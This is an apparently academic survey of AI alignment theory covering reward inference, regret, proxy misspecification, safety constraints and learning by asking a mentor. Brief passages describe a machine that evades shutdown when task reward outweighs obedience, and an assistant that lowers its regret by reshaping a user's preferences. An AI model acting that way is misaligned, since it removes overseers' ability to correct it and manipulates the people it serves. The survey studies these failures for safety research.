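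Suppose a person always files her papers in a drawer. She may want to keep them, she may want nothing and file them regardless, or she may want them destroyed and always choose the worst action for that goal. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her complete policy, so more observation can't distinguish between the explanations.

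A robot that can't rule out any of these objectives can't guarantee low regret. In the tidying example, keeping the papers was worth 10, standing still 0 and shredding them −20. If the person wants the opposite, every value changes sign. Keeping the papers has a regret of 0 under the first objective and 30 under the reversed one. Standing still has regrets of 10 and 20, and shredding has 30 and 0. The two regrets add to 30 whatever the robot does, so one of them is at least 15. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every policy there is some objective under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

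When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also produce the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into an explanation in which she wants nothing. Reversing a sensible explanation also takes only a few more lines, because the program only has to flip the sign of the reward and have the planner flip it back. The strange explanations are therefore always about as short as the shortest one that fits.

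The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to say by how much, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that this explanation is longer is supported by an argument, not a proof. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which this explanation is a single character.

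Armstrong and Mindermann answer their own result by pointing out that people constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up. These judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Designers can build such *normative assumptions* into a machine, and a few simple ones may be enough for it to learn the rest from data. The machine still needs them if it asks the person directly, because her answer is more behaviour, and a strange enough planner would make her say the opposite of what she means. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say about their papers is a modest one.

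The theorem therefore rules out learning the objective from behaviour without any assumptions, but no practical method tries to do that. Assistance games, for example, include a model of how the person errs, but choosing that model isn't easy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that the values people report can change with the order of the questions.

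### Misjudging what the person could have done

Designers can easily make a wrong assumption about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping, and not the cheaper packet beside it that contains more peanuts. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

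They tested such errors in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route available to her, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different set of routes. They measured regret by comparing the resulting policy with that of a robot that knew her real options, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

| The robot's error about her options | Best route | Average regret |
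|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | in both sets | 0.04 |
| Adds some she doesn't have | in both sets | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | in both sets | −0.001 |
| Adds some she doesn't have | only in the robot's set | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | only in the robot's set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice from either set and each error is as likely as its mirror image. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the person's real options are all bad and the route she picks is the worst in the set the robot assumes she chose from. In one case, the robot inferred that she wanted to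 take a long route through as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should err towards assuming that the person had many options, because the worst errors occur when it leaves some out. This is sensible given their evidence, but a robot can also go wrong by including too many options, as the peanut robot did when it included a packet the shopper hadn't noticed. They also generated most of the option sets at random, so the averages are weak evidence of how often real people's habits would cause each error. When they gave the simulated person one realistic habit, considering only routes that end at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

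If a person does something the robot's model rules out, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and switch to a cautious default. The shopper does nothing the model rules out, so the robot can't detect the error this way.

### A small average error and a large regret

Even if the designers have made the right assumptions and the machine learns a reward function that is very nearly correct, its regret can still be close to the maximum. Lukas Fluri and five colleagues, who wrote a paper on this problem for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, call it *error-regret mismatch*. Fluri has also summarised the paper.

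In a simple example, a robot can either keep papers, worth 1, or shred them, worth 0. Shredding makes up one in every 1,000 training examples. The learned reward function scores keeping correctly but also gives shredding a score of 1. Its average error is therefore only 0.001, which most engineers would consider very low. But the two actions now tie, so a robot that maximises the learned score may shred the papers every time, with a regret of 1. If the learned score for shredding were even slightly higher, the robot would always shred them.

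The mismatch occurs because training measures error on one set of situations, and the robot then seeks out others. Fluri and colleagues scale regret from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the gap between the best and worst policies, and ask when a training distribution guarantees regret below a limit L. They show that the guarantee fails whenever a policy with regret of at least L uses only situations and actions that together make up less than ε of the training data, where ε is the average error the designers accept. A reward function can then be correct everywhere else and overrate that policy enough to make it look the best.

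Some guarantee does exist if the training data cover every action in every state, because a small enough average error then forces the learned function to be accurate everywhere. The error that is sure to be small enough is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of values / range of rewards) × (smallest weight in the data) × L.

The range of values is the gap between the best and worst policies. Total reward can't vary by more than 1/(1 − γ) times the range of single rewards, so the limit on ε is at most about 0.71 × L × the smallest weight. With a million combinations of state and action, the smallest weight is at most one in a million. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 then requires an average error below 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues prove that the formula is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

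In some cases no training distribution is safe. Suppose a chatbot could give a harmful answer in 100 styles, such as in another language or with every space replaced by a cat emoji. At least one style must make up no more than 1% of the training data. If the designers accept an average error of 1%, the reward model can badly overrate harmful answers in that style without exceeding the limit.

Developers of chatbots usually add a penalty (regularisation) that discourages the trained model from moving far from the original one. Fluri and colleagues prove that, even with this penalty, a reward model with a small average error can produce a bad policy. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 1 and a harmful answer is worth 0. The original model gives the harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 3. With the usual penalty, the best policy weights each answer's original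 probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the trained model gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time, although the mistaken score added only 0.000003 to the average error. Raising λ to 1 would prevent this, but not if the mistaken score were 20, which would add only 0.00002 to the average error. A stronger penalty also limits how much the model can improve. Fluri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, which is how developers commonly train them.

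The strongest objection to these proofs is that they describe worst cases. A training distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward function would pass as accurate on it, however unlikely training is to produce that function, and neural networks often do better than worst-case theory predicts. Fluri and colleagues accept this and call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. They think the mismatch may help explain jailbreaks, the unusual prompts that get chatbots to misbehave, but they haven't shown that it does.

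Another reply is to collect better data. A training distribution is safe for a policy trained without a penalty if and only if it satisfies a certain list of inequalities. However, calculating these inequalities requires the true reward function, so a designer who could run this test wouldn't need to learn the reward.

### What happens to the things left out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

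In the main example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. The numbers below are for one such case, in which no attribute can fall below zero.

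| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system increases both the proxy and the true value. The proxy then keeps rising while the true value falls, eventually below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, it drives every attribute omitted from the proxy to its minimum, because any resources still spent on one could go to an attribute the proxy includes.

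The loss in the table is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. In general, optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough takes the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every u, the feasible states with a true value of at least u must form a compact set. Under some further technical conditions, this holds if, for example, each further increase in an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designers choose, or on how the robot optimises them.

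Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy also values the other attributes as the person does, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it's hard to leave attributes unchanged if nobody has listed them. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes that matter most to her at the time, relative to the resources they require. In the table, she would stop the system at the second row, where all four matter equally. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change things faster than she can respond, or interfere with her revisions. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in their model, but she still has to know how much she cares about each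 attribute.

Listing every attribute doesn't solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently than the person does. In the recommendation example, a proxy that gives revenue and quality ten times the weight of the other two ends with a true value of 15.5, still below the starting 16. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind drives the true value to a given level or lower if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a state that bad. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. In their restaurant example, the AI manager's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it still ends up serving as many terrible meals as it can.

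They also show that a proxy can lead to disaster even if it rarely disagrees with people's true values. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent that agrees with people on three settings but values the crash most highly is wrong about only a quarter of them. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and being wrong about one could be enough to cause a crash. If states vary continuously, a proxy can meet any limit on the rate and size of disagreements, short of perfect agreement, and still rank the worst state highest. It matches the true values everywhere except in a tiny region around that state, where it assigns far too high a value. This is essentially the mistake of the robot that overrates shredding.

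Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they admit that the spiked proxy isn't very natural. They suggest limiting how hard a machine optimises, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. Such a machine would rarely land on a thin spike, but it would also rarely find the best action.

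### Does the person have one objective?

The regret standard assumes there is a true θ to learn. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that people's values don't have this form, and that no fixed description of them is enough to keep a very capable machine aligned. The argument is philosophical, not a theorem, and rests on Hume's point that facts about what people do can't establish what they ought to do, along with two further problems.

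One problem is that values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. Suppose a robot has one free afternoon and can either restore a person's family letters or help her son with his homework. She can't rank the two. If they were equal in value, ten extra minutes on the letters would make her prefer that option, but they don't. No assignment of a single number to each option fits her attitude, so regret is undefined for this choice. The other problem is that a widely used machine changes the world its values describe. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that must obtain consent and becomes so trusted that people agree to things they would otherwise have refused. It still obtains consent, but that consent no longer protects everything it was supposed to.

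A designer of assistance games can reply that nobody has to describe human values in advance. The machine starts out uncertain and keeps learning, and by Spizzirri's own account the trap applies only once a specification stops changing. Spizzirri answers that assuming a utility function and estimating it from data just moves the problem to the assumption, which is itself a claim about values.

That answer is partly right, because the machine's belief can change only within Θ. But Spizzirri goes too far when he says that Berlin's argument shows the assumption to be false. Berlin's view is influential, but philosophers still dispute it. Even if values are incommensurable, much of the regret standard survives. A robot can consider every reasonable way of weighing the letters against the homework, and shredding the letters is bad under all of them. Minimax regret still applies to such a set of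 weightings, though it can't determine which of the two good options is better, and perhaps nothing can. Spizzirri objects that the robot must eventually choose, and so must favour some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask. But people face the same choice, and we don't usually call them misaligned for picking one.

Changing preferences are harder to handle. Suppose a person values an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of videos at 4. Her assistant plays videos every night until she values reading at 2 and videos at 6. Its regret for another night of videos is 6 by her old objective and 0 by her new one. An assistant judged by the new objective can therefore lower its regret by changing her preferences instead of satisfying them. Designers could judge the assistant by her old objective, but it would then have to ignore every sincere change of mind.

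The problem of scale returns when several people share a house. If one resident values a quiet evening at 5 and another values music at 4, the robot should keep quiet to minimise their total regret. If the second resident had described the same preferences with numbers twice as large, music would count for 8 and the robot should play it. The robot cannot learn which scale is right by watching them. The household has to agree on one, or give the robot another rule for deciding whose wishes come first.

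Spizzirri thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. His main concern is autonomous systems that outgrow them.

### The same objections to an unsafe set

An engineer who writes an unsafe set avoids some of these problems. She decides what to forbid instead of inferring it from behaviour, so she doesn't have to separate preferences from mistakes unless she learns the set from data. People who can't agree on how to weigh letters against homework can still agree that a robot mustn't break their arms. One physical rule can also cover a huge number of states. "No two trains on the same stretch of track" excludes crashes for any number of switches, without anyone having to list the settings.

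Constraints also require less information than a full objective. If the recommendation system in the table had to keep diversity and well-being at 4 or more, it would end with a true value of 19.7 instead of 14.1, even though its proxy still ignored both. The engineer wouldn't need to know how much either is worth compared with revenue, but she would need to think of both. If she forgot well-being, the system would drive it to zero. She would also have to choose the minimums, and setting each to 7 would leave the system stuck where it started.

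The objection about omissions therefore applies to both standards. It may be worse for the unsafe set in one respect, because a planner that optimises a proxy will exploit whatever the engineer forgot to forbid, and the filter won't stop it. The engineer also faces the dispute about values, as the choice of braking limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety showed. If two constraints can't both hold, somebody has to rank them, and a list of constraints written for today's machines can go out of date as easily as a reward function.

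Two of the researchers who proposed those rules for driverless cars have since suggested a middle course. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace the single objective with many requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark. They are concerned about rare hazards. A driving model that copies people slightly better on wide, empty roads can have a lower average error than a rival even if it is much more likely to hit something unexpected. With a separate requirement for hazards, good results on empty roads can't make up for poor results on hazards.

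Engineers would train the machine on some requirements and test it on others. With the simpler of the two testing methods, about 3,500 new requirements with ten test cases each are enough to estimate how much better the machine performs on the training requirements than on the whole collection, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the engineers draw the new requirements independently from a collection that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing representative requirements remains an open problem. Testing on the collection also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought to include.

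## Proofs that combine constraints with regret

Several researchers have tried to combine the two standards, using constraints for the worst outcomes and regret for everything else. They do this partly because a machine can satisfy a regret bound and still cause a disaster.

Typical regret bounds in online learning grow roughly with √T, where T is the number of rounds (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*). Ignoring constants, total regret over 10,000 rounds can reach 100, an average of 0.01 per round. Researchers call an algorithm with this bound "no-regret" because the average approaches zero as T grows. But the same bound permits 100 losses of size 1. That is an excellent result if each loss is a visitor ignoring an advertisement, but if each loss is a patient dying in surgery, a no-regret algorithm can still cause 100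 deaths.

Plaut and colleagues call an irreparable error a *catastrophe*. A driverless car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, yet most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on being able to recover from any mistake. They essentially learn by trying every kind of behaviour, which would be dangerous in a surgical robot.

### Penalties and constraints

A constraint can forbid a risk regardless of the gain, whereas a heavier penalty for disasters deters it only when the gain is small enough. Suppose an action gains 2 points and has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100. Its average value is 2 − 1 = 1, so a machine that minimises expected regret will take it. A constraint that caps the chance of the loss at 0.1% forbids the action. The designer could also get the machine to refuse by counting the loss as slightly more than 200, but the machine would accept the same risk if the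 gain rose to 20.

In general, a machine accepts a risk when the gain is larger than the chance of disaster times the penalty. A penalty of 2,000 matches the 0.1% cap only when the gain is exactly 2:

| Gain from the action | Highest risk accepted with a penalty of 2,000 | Highest risk allowed by the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% |

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove two results about the shortcomings of penalties. A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates both. On each trip it can take a road, worth 10 points, or a footpath, worth 6. The road passes a school, so the robot may use it on at most half of its trips. Its best policy is to take the road exactly half the time, which averages 8 points. If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty for each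 road trip, no penalty reliably produces this policy. Below 4 points, the robot always takes the road, and above 4 it never does. At exactly 4, the routes are equally good, so always taking the road is also optimal.

On days with urgent parcels, the road might be worth 20. A penalty of 14 would then make the routes equal, so a single penalty can't fit both kinds of day, while the constraint doesn't need to change.

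A finite penalty can enforce an outright ban if the robot knows which actions break the ban and the possible gains are limited. A penalty of 15 keeps the robot off the road on both kinds of day. Finite penalties stop working when an action might break the ban but probably won't, because any finite penalty is worth risking if the chance of incurring it is small enough.

An infinite penalty would rule out every such risk. Inala and colleagues make a similar assumption about people in their model of traffic, where the robot's only information about a driver's reward function is that every unsafe state is worth minus infinity. This suits a filter that checks which states are possible, but it is much less useful for a machine that compares averages. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and one with a 50% chance both have an average value of minus infinity, so the machine can't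 rank them.

### Losses that no gain can outweigh

*Lexicographic* utilities give some losses absolute priority without using infinite numbers. Each outcome gets a list of scores, and the machine compares outcomes by the first score, using the second only to break ties. No number of small gains in the second score can make up for a loss in the first, whereas under ordinary utilities, which are *Archimedean*, enough small gains outweigh any large loss.

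*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) addresses the shutdown problem, which is how to build a machine that shuts down when somebody presses a button, neither causes nor prevents the press, and otherwise does its job well. Suppose the designer adds a score for obeying the button to a score for the task. If obeying is worth 50 and finishing the task is worth 60, the machine does better by evading shutdown. If the designer raises the score for obeying to 1,000, the machine still does better by evading shutdown whenever a task is worth more than 1,000.

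Benavoli and colleagues make two changes. The first makes the score for shutting down depend on what the person has said, because the instruction shows whether they want the machine on or off. The second ranks obedience to that instruction first, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for evading it. They suggest that chatbots could similarly rank a developer's instructions above a user's, and add that this pattern would be hard for a machine to learn from data about people's preferences.

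Strict priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a machine has a 0.0001% chance of missing a shutdown instruction if it works normally, and a 0.00009% chance if it spends all day checking the button. If minimizing this chance takes strict priority, the machine will check the button all day, because its task matters only when the two chances are exactly equal. With a cap of 0.1% on the chance, both options are acceptable, so the machine works normally. The cap is therefore more practical, although somebody has to choose its value.

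### Values and needs

Designers also have to decide which losses deserve this protection. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's *values*, which the machine should promote as far as it can, from her *needs*, which it must never violate. They model values as the objective and needs as constraints, and define safety as "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times". Violations include injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm, so the unsafe set includes much more than collisions.

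In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells her to put a bowl in the microwave, nothing has gone wrong yet, but she may choose a metal one. The safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl. Like a car approaching stopped traffic, the chatbot has to act before the danger arrives. It also has to consider how the child might respond, which it would not do if it judged each answer on its own.

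Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a safety filter can, in principle, protect people in such conversations. The system never enters the failure set, whatever its ordinary policy proposes, provided that it starts in a state from which its fallback is safe, its model of the interaction is right, and the person's behaviour stays within assumed limits. When they wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for physical machines.

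The failure set in the theorem consists of internal states in which the AI system judges that a need may have been violated, so a system that can't recognise an injury can satisfy the theorem while the person gets hurt. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that this set differs from the real failures, and give the example of a chatbot that doesn't detect how a racist remark has affected a user.

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a system should keep people safe under any conceivable behaviour, because it can't be sure what they are thinking. But a sufficiently determined person can hurt herself with almost any information, including a recipe, so a chatbot might have to say nothing to meet this standard. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let designers exclude some behaviour, such as harming oneself while aware of the consequences. That is sensible, but it leaves out people who may need protection the most.

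#### Who decides what counts as a need?

Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways for a system to find out:

| Source | Whose need | How it reaches the system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | everybody's | designers write down what society's representatives decide | a ban on dangerous or racist answers |
| Common sense | everybody's | the model absorbs it from its training data | not being electrocuted |
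| Direct feedback | one person's | she tells the system | a severe food allergy |
| Need reading | one person's | the system infers it from her behaviour | a topic that distresses her because of past trauma |

None of these avoids the problems of learning an objective or listing an unsafe set. Designers can forget a factory rule. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a system can't infer what matters to someone from her behavior without assumptions about how people err. A wrong inference may even do more damage here, because the system would enforce an imagined need however much that conflicted with her real wishes. The evidence that language models have enough common sense to fill the gaps consisted of a few conversations with GPT-4.

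The boundary is hard to draw. The papers in the tidying example might be old drafts or the only copy of a thesis due tomorrow. People don't treat even staying alive as an absolute need, since they accept a small risk of death when they drive to the cinema. A need, in Bajcsy and Fisac's sense, may therefore be something whose loss would be so bad that people want a strict limit on its probability. People would set that limit differently, so a designer who sets one for everybody overrides some of them.

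### Asking for help

In another approach, the designer doesn't list the needs and the machine learns by asking a person what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a machine that sees a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what she would do. The machine's payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs together gives its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Its regret after T rounds is

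(the product of the mentor's payoffs) − (the product of the machine's payoffs).

The comparison is with the mentor, who need not be perfect.

This standard is demanding because the chances of staying safe in each round multiply. A machine that is 99.99% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. If the mentor is always safe, the machine's regret is 0.63, although its average extra risk per round is only 0.0001. To keep the total risk at 1%, the machine would have to limit its risk to about one in a million per round.

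Plaut and colleagues therefore require *total* regret to approach zero as T grows, while ordinary online learning requires this only of average regret. This is possible even though more rounds give the machine more chances to fail, because T is the planned length of the deployment, and the designer can make the machine more cautious from the start if it will run for longer. The machine must also ask for help in a smaller and smaller proportion of rounds as T grows.

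Asking is useful only if the machine can apply an answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: if the mentor took an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x adds at most

L × (the distance between x and x′)

to the risk, compared with what she would do in x. The constant L measures how quickly her advice becomes unreliable. With an L of 1, advice from a situation 0.001 away adds a risk of at most 0.001.

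Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed in general. Suppose that each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range divides into 1,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but the machine can learn which one only by asking the mentor in that section. A machine that asks 100 questions must guess in at least 900 sections. With an L of 1, a wrong guess can have an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 4,000. But over a million rounds the machine guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so a catastrophe is practically certain, even though the mentor would never have caused one.

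The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For one type of class, a learner that sees the right answer after every guess makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long it continues. The machine can then predict what the mentor would do and go ahead if she has taken that action in a situation within some small distance ε. Otherwise it asks. Each wrong prediction adds a risk of at most Lε, so with an L of 1, an ε of 0.001 and 20 wrong predictions, the total added risk is at most 0.02. This method also limits the harm from each mistake, whereas under the limit on surprises that Amin and colleagues proved, any one surprise could be a disaster.

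The machine never observes its payoffs, which is realistic because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Since the guarantee doesn't rely on observed payoffs, it holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. This helps when the objective is hidden, because the mentor's actions provide information about which losses would be catastrophic, and the machine doesn't need a correct belief about them.

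#### From avoiding catastrophe to doing the job

A machine can avoid catastrophe without being useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to a machine that must also earn reward, with a proof in three steps.

The proof starts with an ordinary learner that sees every right answer and turns it into an *active learner*, which sees an answer only when it asks. The active learner asks in randomly chosen rounds and learns only from those rounds. If it asks in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds on average, and the original learner would make at most 5 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, the active learner's expected number of mistakes over all 10,000 rounds is at most 50. Adding the check for unfamiliar situations then turns the active learner into a machine that avoids catastrophe.

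The last step shows that such a machine also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If R is its total regret in the catastrophe problem, now measured by adding payoffs, its shortfall in reward over T rounds is at most (T + 1)R. With 10,000 rounds and an R of 0.001, it loses at most about 10 points out of a possible 10,000. The shortfall comes partly from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same state and partly from ending up in worse states. To limit the first part, the proof assumes that an action the mentor took in one state earns nearly as much as her own choice would in a similar state. To limit the second, it shows that the machine is almost as likely as the mentor to reach any group of states.

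This comparison gives the mentor and the machine separate runs from the same starting point. Plaut and colleagues explain why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some definitions of regret compare the mentor and the machine only in the states the machine reaches, so a machine that enters Hell has no further regret, since nobody could do better there. With separate runs, it has almost the largest regret possible. A machine without a mentor or any other information can only guess which action is which.

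The guarantee becomes very weak when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on R shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Bringing that factor down to 0.01 takes 100 million rounds when n is 1 and 10⁴⁴ rounds when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, although they expect that starting with recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably.

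They also assume that the machine can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. If the tidying robot measures the shredder and the drawer as nearly the same place, it will treat shredding as familiar after watching the person file a document. Local generalisation then fails, and the guarantee no longer holds. Safety also depends on the mentor, since a machine with no regret against a careless mentor is as dangerous as she is. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that if no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use the machine at all.

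### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor for every machine could be expensive. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) instead let the machine abstain, which is always safe and earns zero reward. If the machine acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in a familiar situation but may fail elsewhere. Acting can earn at most 1 point but can lose any number of points, and the reward falls by at most L points for each unit of distance from the familiar situation.

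Caution is provably necessary. Many standard algorithms begin by trying each action once, but if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a machine that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone.

Caution isn't always enough to keep average regret low, though. Suppose L is 1 and all of a machine's 1,000 rounds present situations at a distance of 1,000. Acting might gain 1 point every time, or it might lose 999. If the machine never acts, it could miss 1,000 points, but if it acts once to find out, it could lose 999. Either choice risks a regret of about 1,000, so no algorithm can guarantee a low average regret.

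Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret approaches zero when the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever it has learned that acting is harmful. The trusted distance is larger for longer deployments, because the machine can tolerate a larger mistake when it has more rounds to use what it learns. Here too, the guarantee weakens rapidly as situations take more numbers to describe.

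The main assumption is that doing nothing is safe. That is reasonable for a program that recommends medical treatments and can leave a case to a doctor, but not for a car in a motorway lane.

### Learning constraints from people with different goals

Machines can also learn constraints by watching several people who want different things but follow the same rules. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method looks for highly rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but didn't, and infers that a constraint forbids it. Demonstrations of different tasks help narrow the constraints down, because with too little variety the method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do.

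This reasoning requires knowing what the expert would have gained by acting differently. A driver who ignores a shortcut may be obeying a rule, or she may prefer the view on the longer route. Much of the research avoids this problem by assuming that the rewards are visible. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) still makes this assumption.

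Lindner and colleagues' method permits only averages of behaviour that somebody has safely demonstrated. It doesn't need the rewards because it doesn't try to work out what the demonstrators were avoiding. Suppose one courier passes a school four times a day and a hospital never, another passes the hospital four times and the school never, and a third passes neither. If the rules limit average numbers of passes, a robot that passes each building twice a day also obeys them, because it is halfway between the first two couriers. Passing each building three times a day may be perfectly safe, but the couriers' behaviour can't establish that, because no mixture of the three produces it.

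The set of mixtures is the largest set that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe. Lindner and colleagues define regret as the value of the best policy that obeys the true constraints, minus the value of the best policy in the set of mixtures. This definition combines the two standards, because gains that the robot could get only by breaking the constraints don't count toward regret. They prove that regret approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators pursue sufficiently varied goals reasonably well. The policies in the set are safe even if the demonstrators are unskilled, as long as they obey the constraints.

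They tested the method on simulated grids and at a simulated road junction. On the grids it always returned safe policies, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning violated the constraints. At the junction, the robot learned from simulated drivers turning left and right, then had to go straight on. It stayed safe and, with about 200 demonstrations, performed well. When its software couldn't find a permitted policy, it stopped before the junction and received no reward. The inverse reinforcement learning methods usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. These methods violated the constraints more often on new tasks, probably because the penalties they had learned were no longer the right size, as in the example of the urgent parcels.

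These constraints are cumulative, so they don't rule out a collision on a particular trip. The method also needs a list of relevant features, and safe demonstrations to start with. If one of the couriers had been breaking the rules, the robot would have learned that her behaviour was allowed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending proofs of safety to AI systems in general. Such a proof needs a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. Critical infrastructure already has to meet strict standards, and the paper argues that equally safety-critical AI systems should face standards at least as strict. Developers would have to provide evidence of safety for systems above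 some level of risk or capability.

Placing the burden of proof on developers is a reasonable policy even if the mathematics turns out to be difficult. But such a guarantee depends on an accurate world model and a correct specification. In the braking example, the model left out half a second of delay, so the car crashed despite the proof of safety. The model for a chatbot would have to predict how people respond to what they read, which is far harder than predicting how a car brakes. The specification could go beyond physical safety and set a limit on regret, but somebody would still have to write it, and the verifier can't check whether it is correct.

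### Harm compared with a default

Counterfactual harm is a third criterion, alongside regret and safe sets. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) builds on a widely accepted philosophical definition, which compares how well off a person is with how well off she would have been if the machine had not acted. The comparison can also be with any other default action or policy. If the default in the tidying example is to stand still, the robot that shreds the papers does 20 points of harm. The idle robot does no harm, although its regret against the best available policy is 10. The robot that grazes her arm also does no harm, because its tidying leaves her better off overall.

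The criterion can also separate policies with equal regret. Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients would recover without treatment and the other 50 would die. One drug cures 30 of those 50 and hurts nobody. Another cures all 50 but kills 20 patients who would have recovered without it. Both leave 80 patients alive, so they have the same value and regret if only the number of survivors matters. Many doctors would still consider it important that the second drug harms 20 people and the first harms none. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug, so measuring this harm requires a causal model. The amount of harm also depends on the default. If the household normally employs a cleaner who tidies the room and keeps the papers, a robot that replaces her and stands still does 10 points of harm.

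## Experiments that hide the objective from the agent

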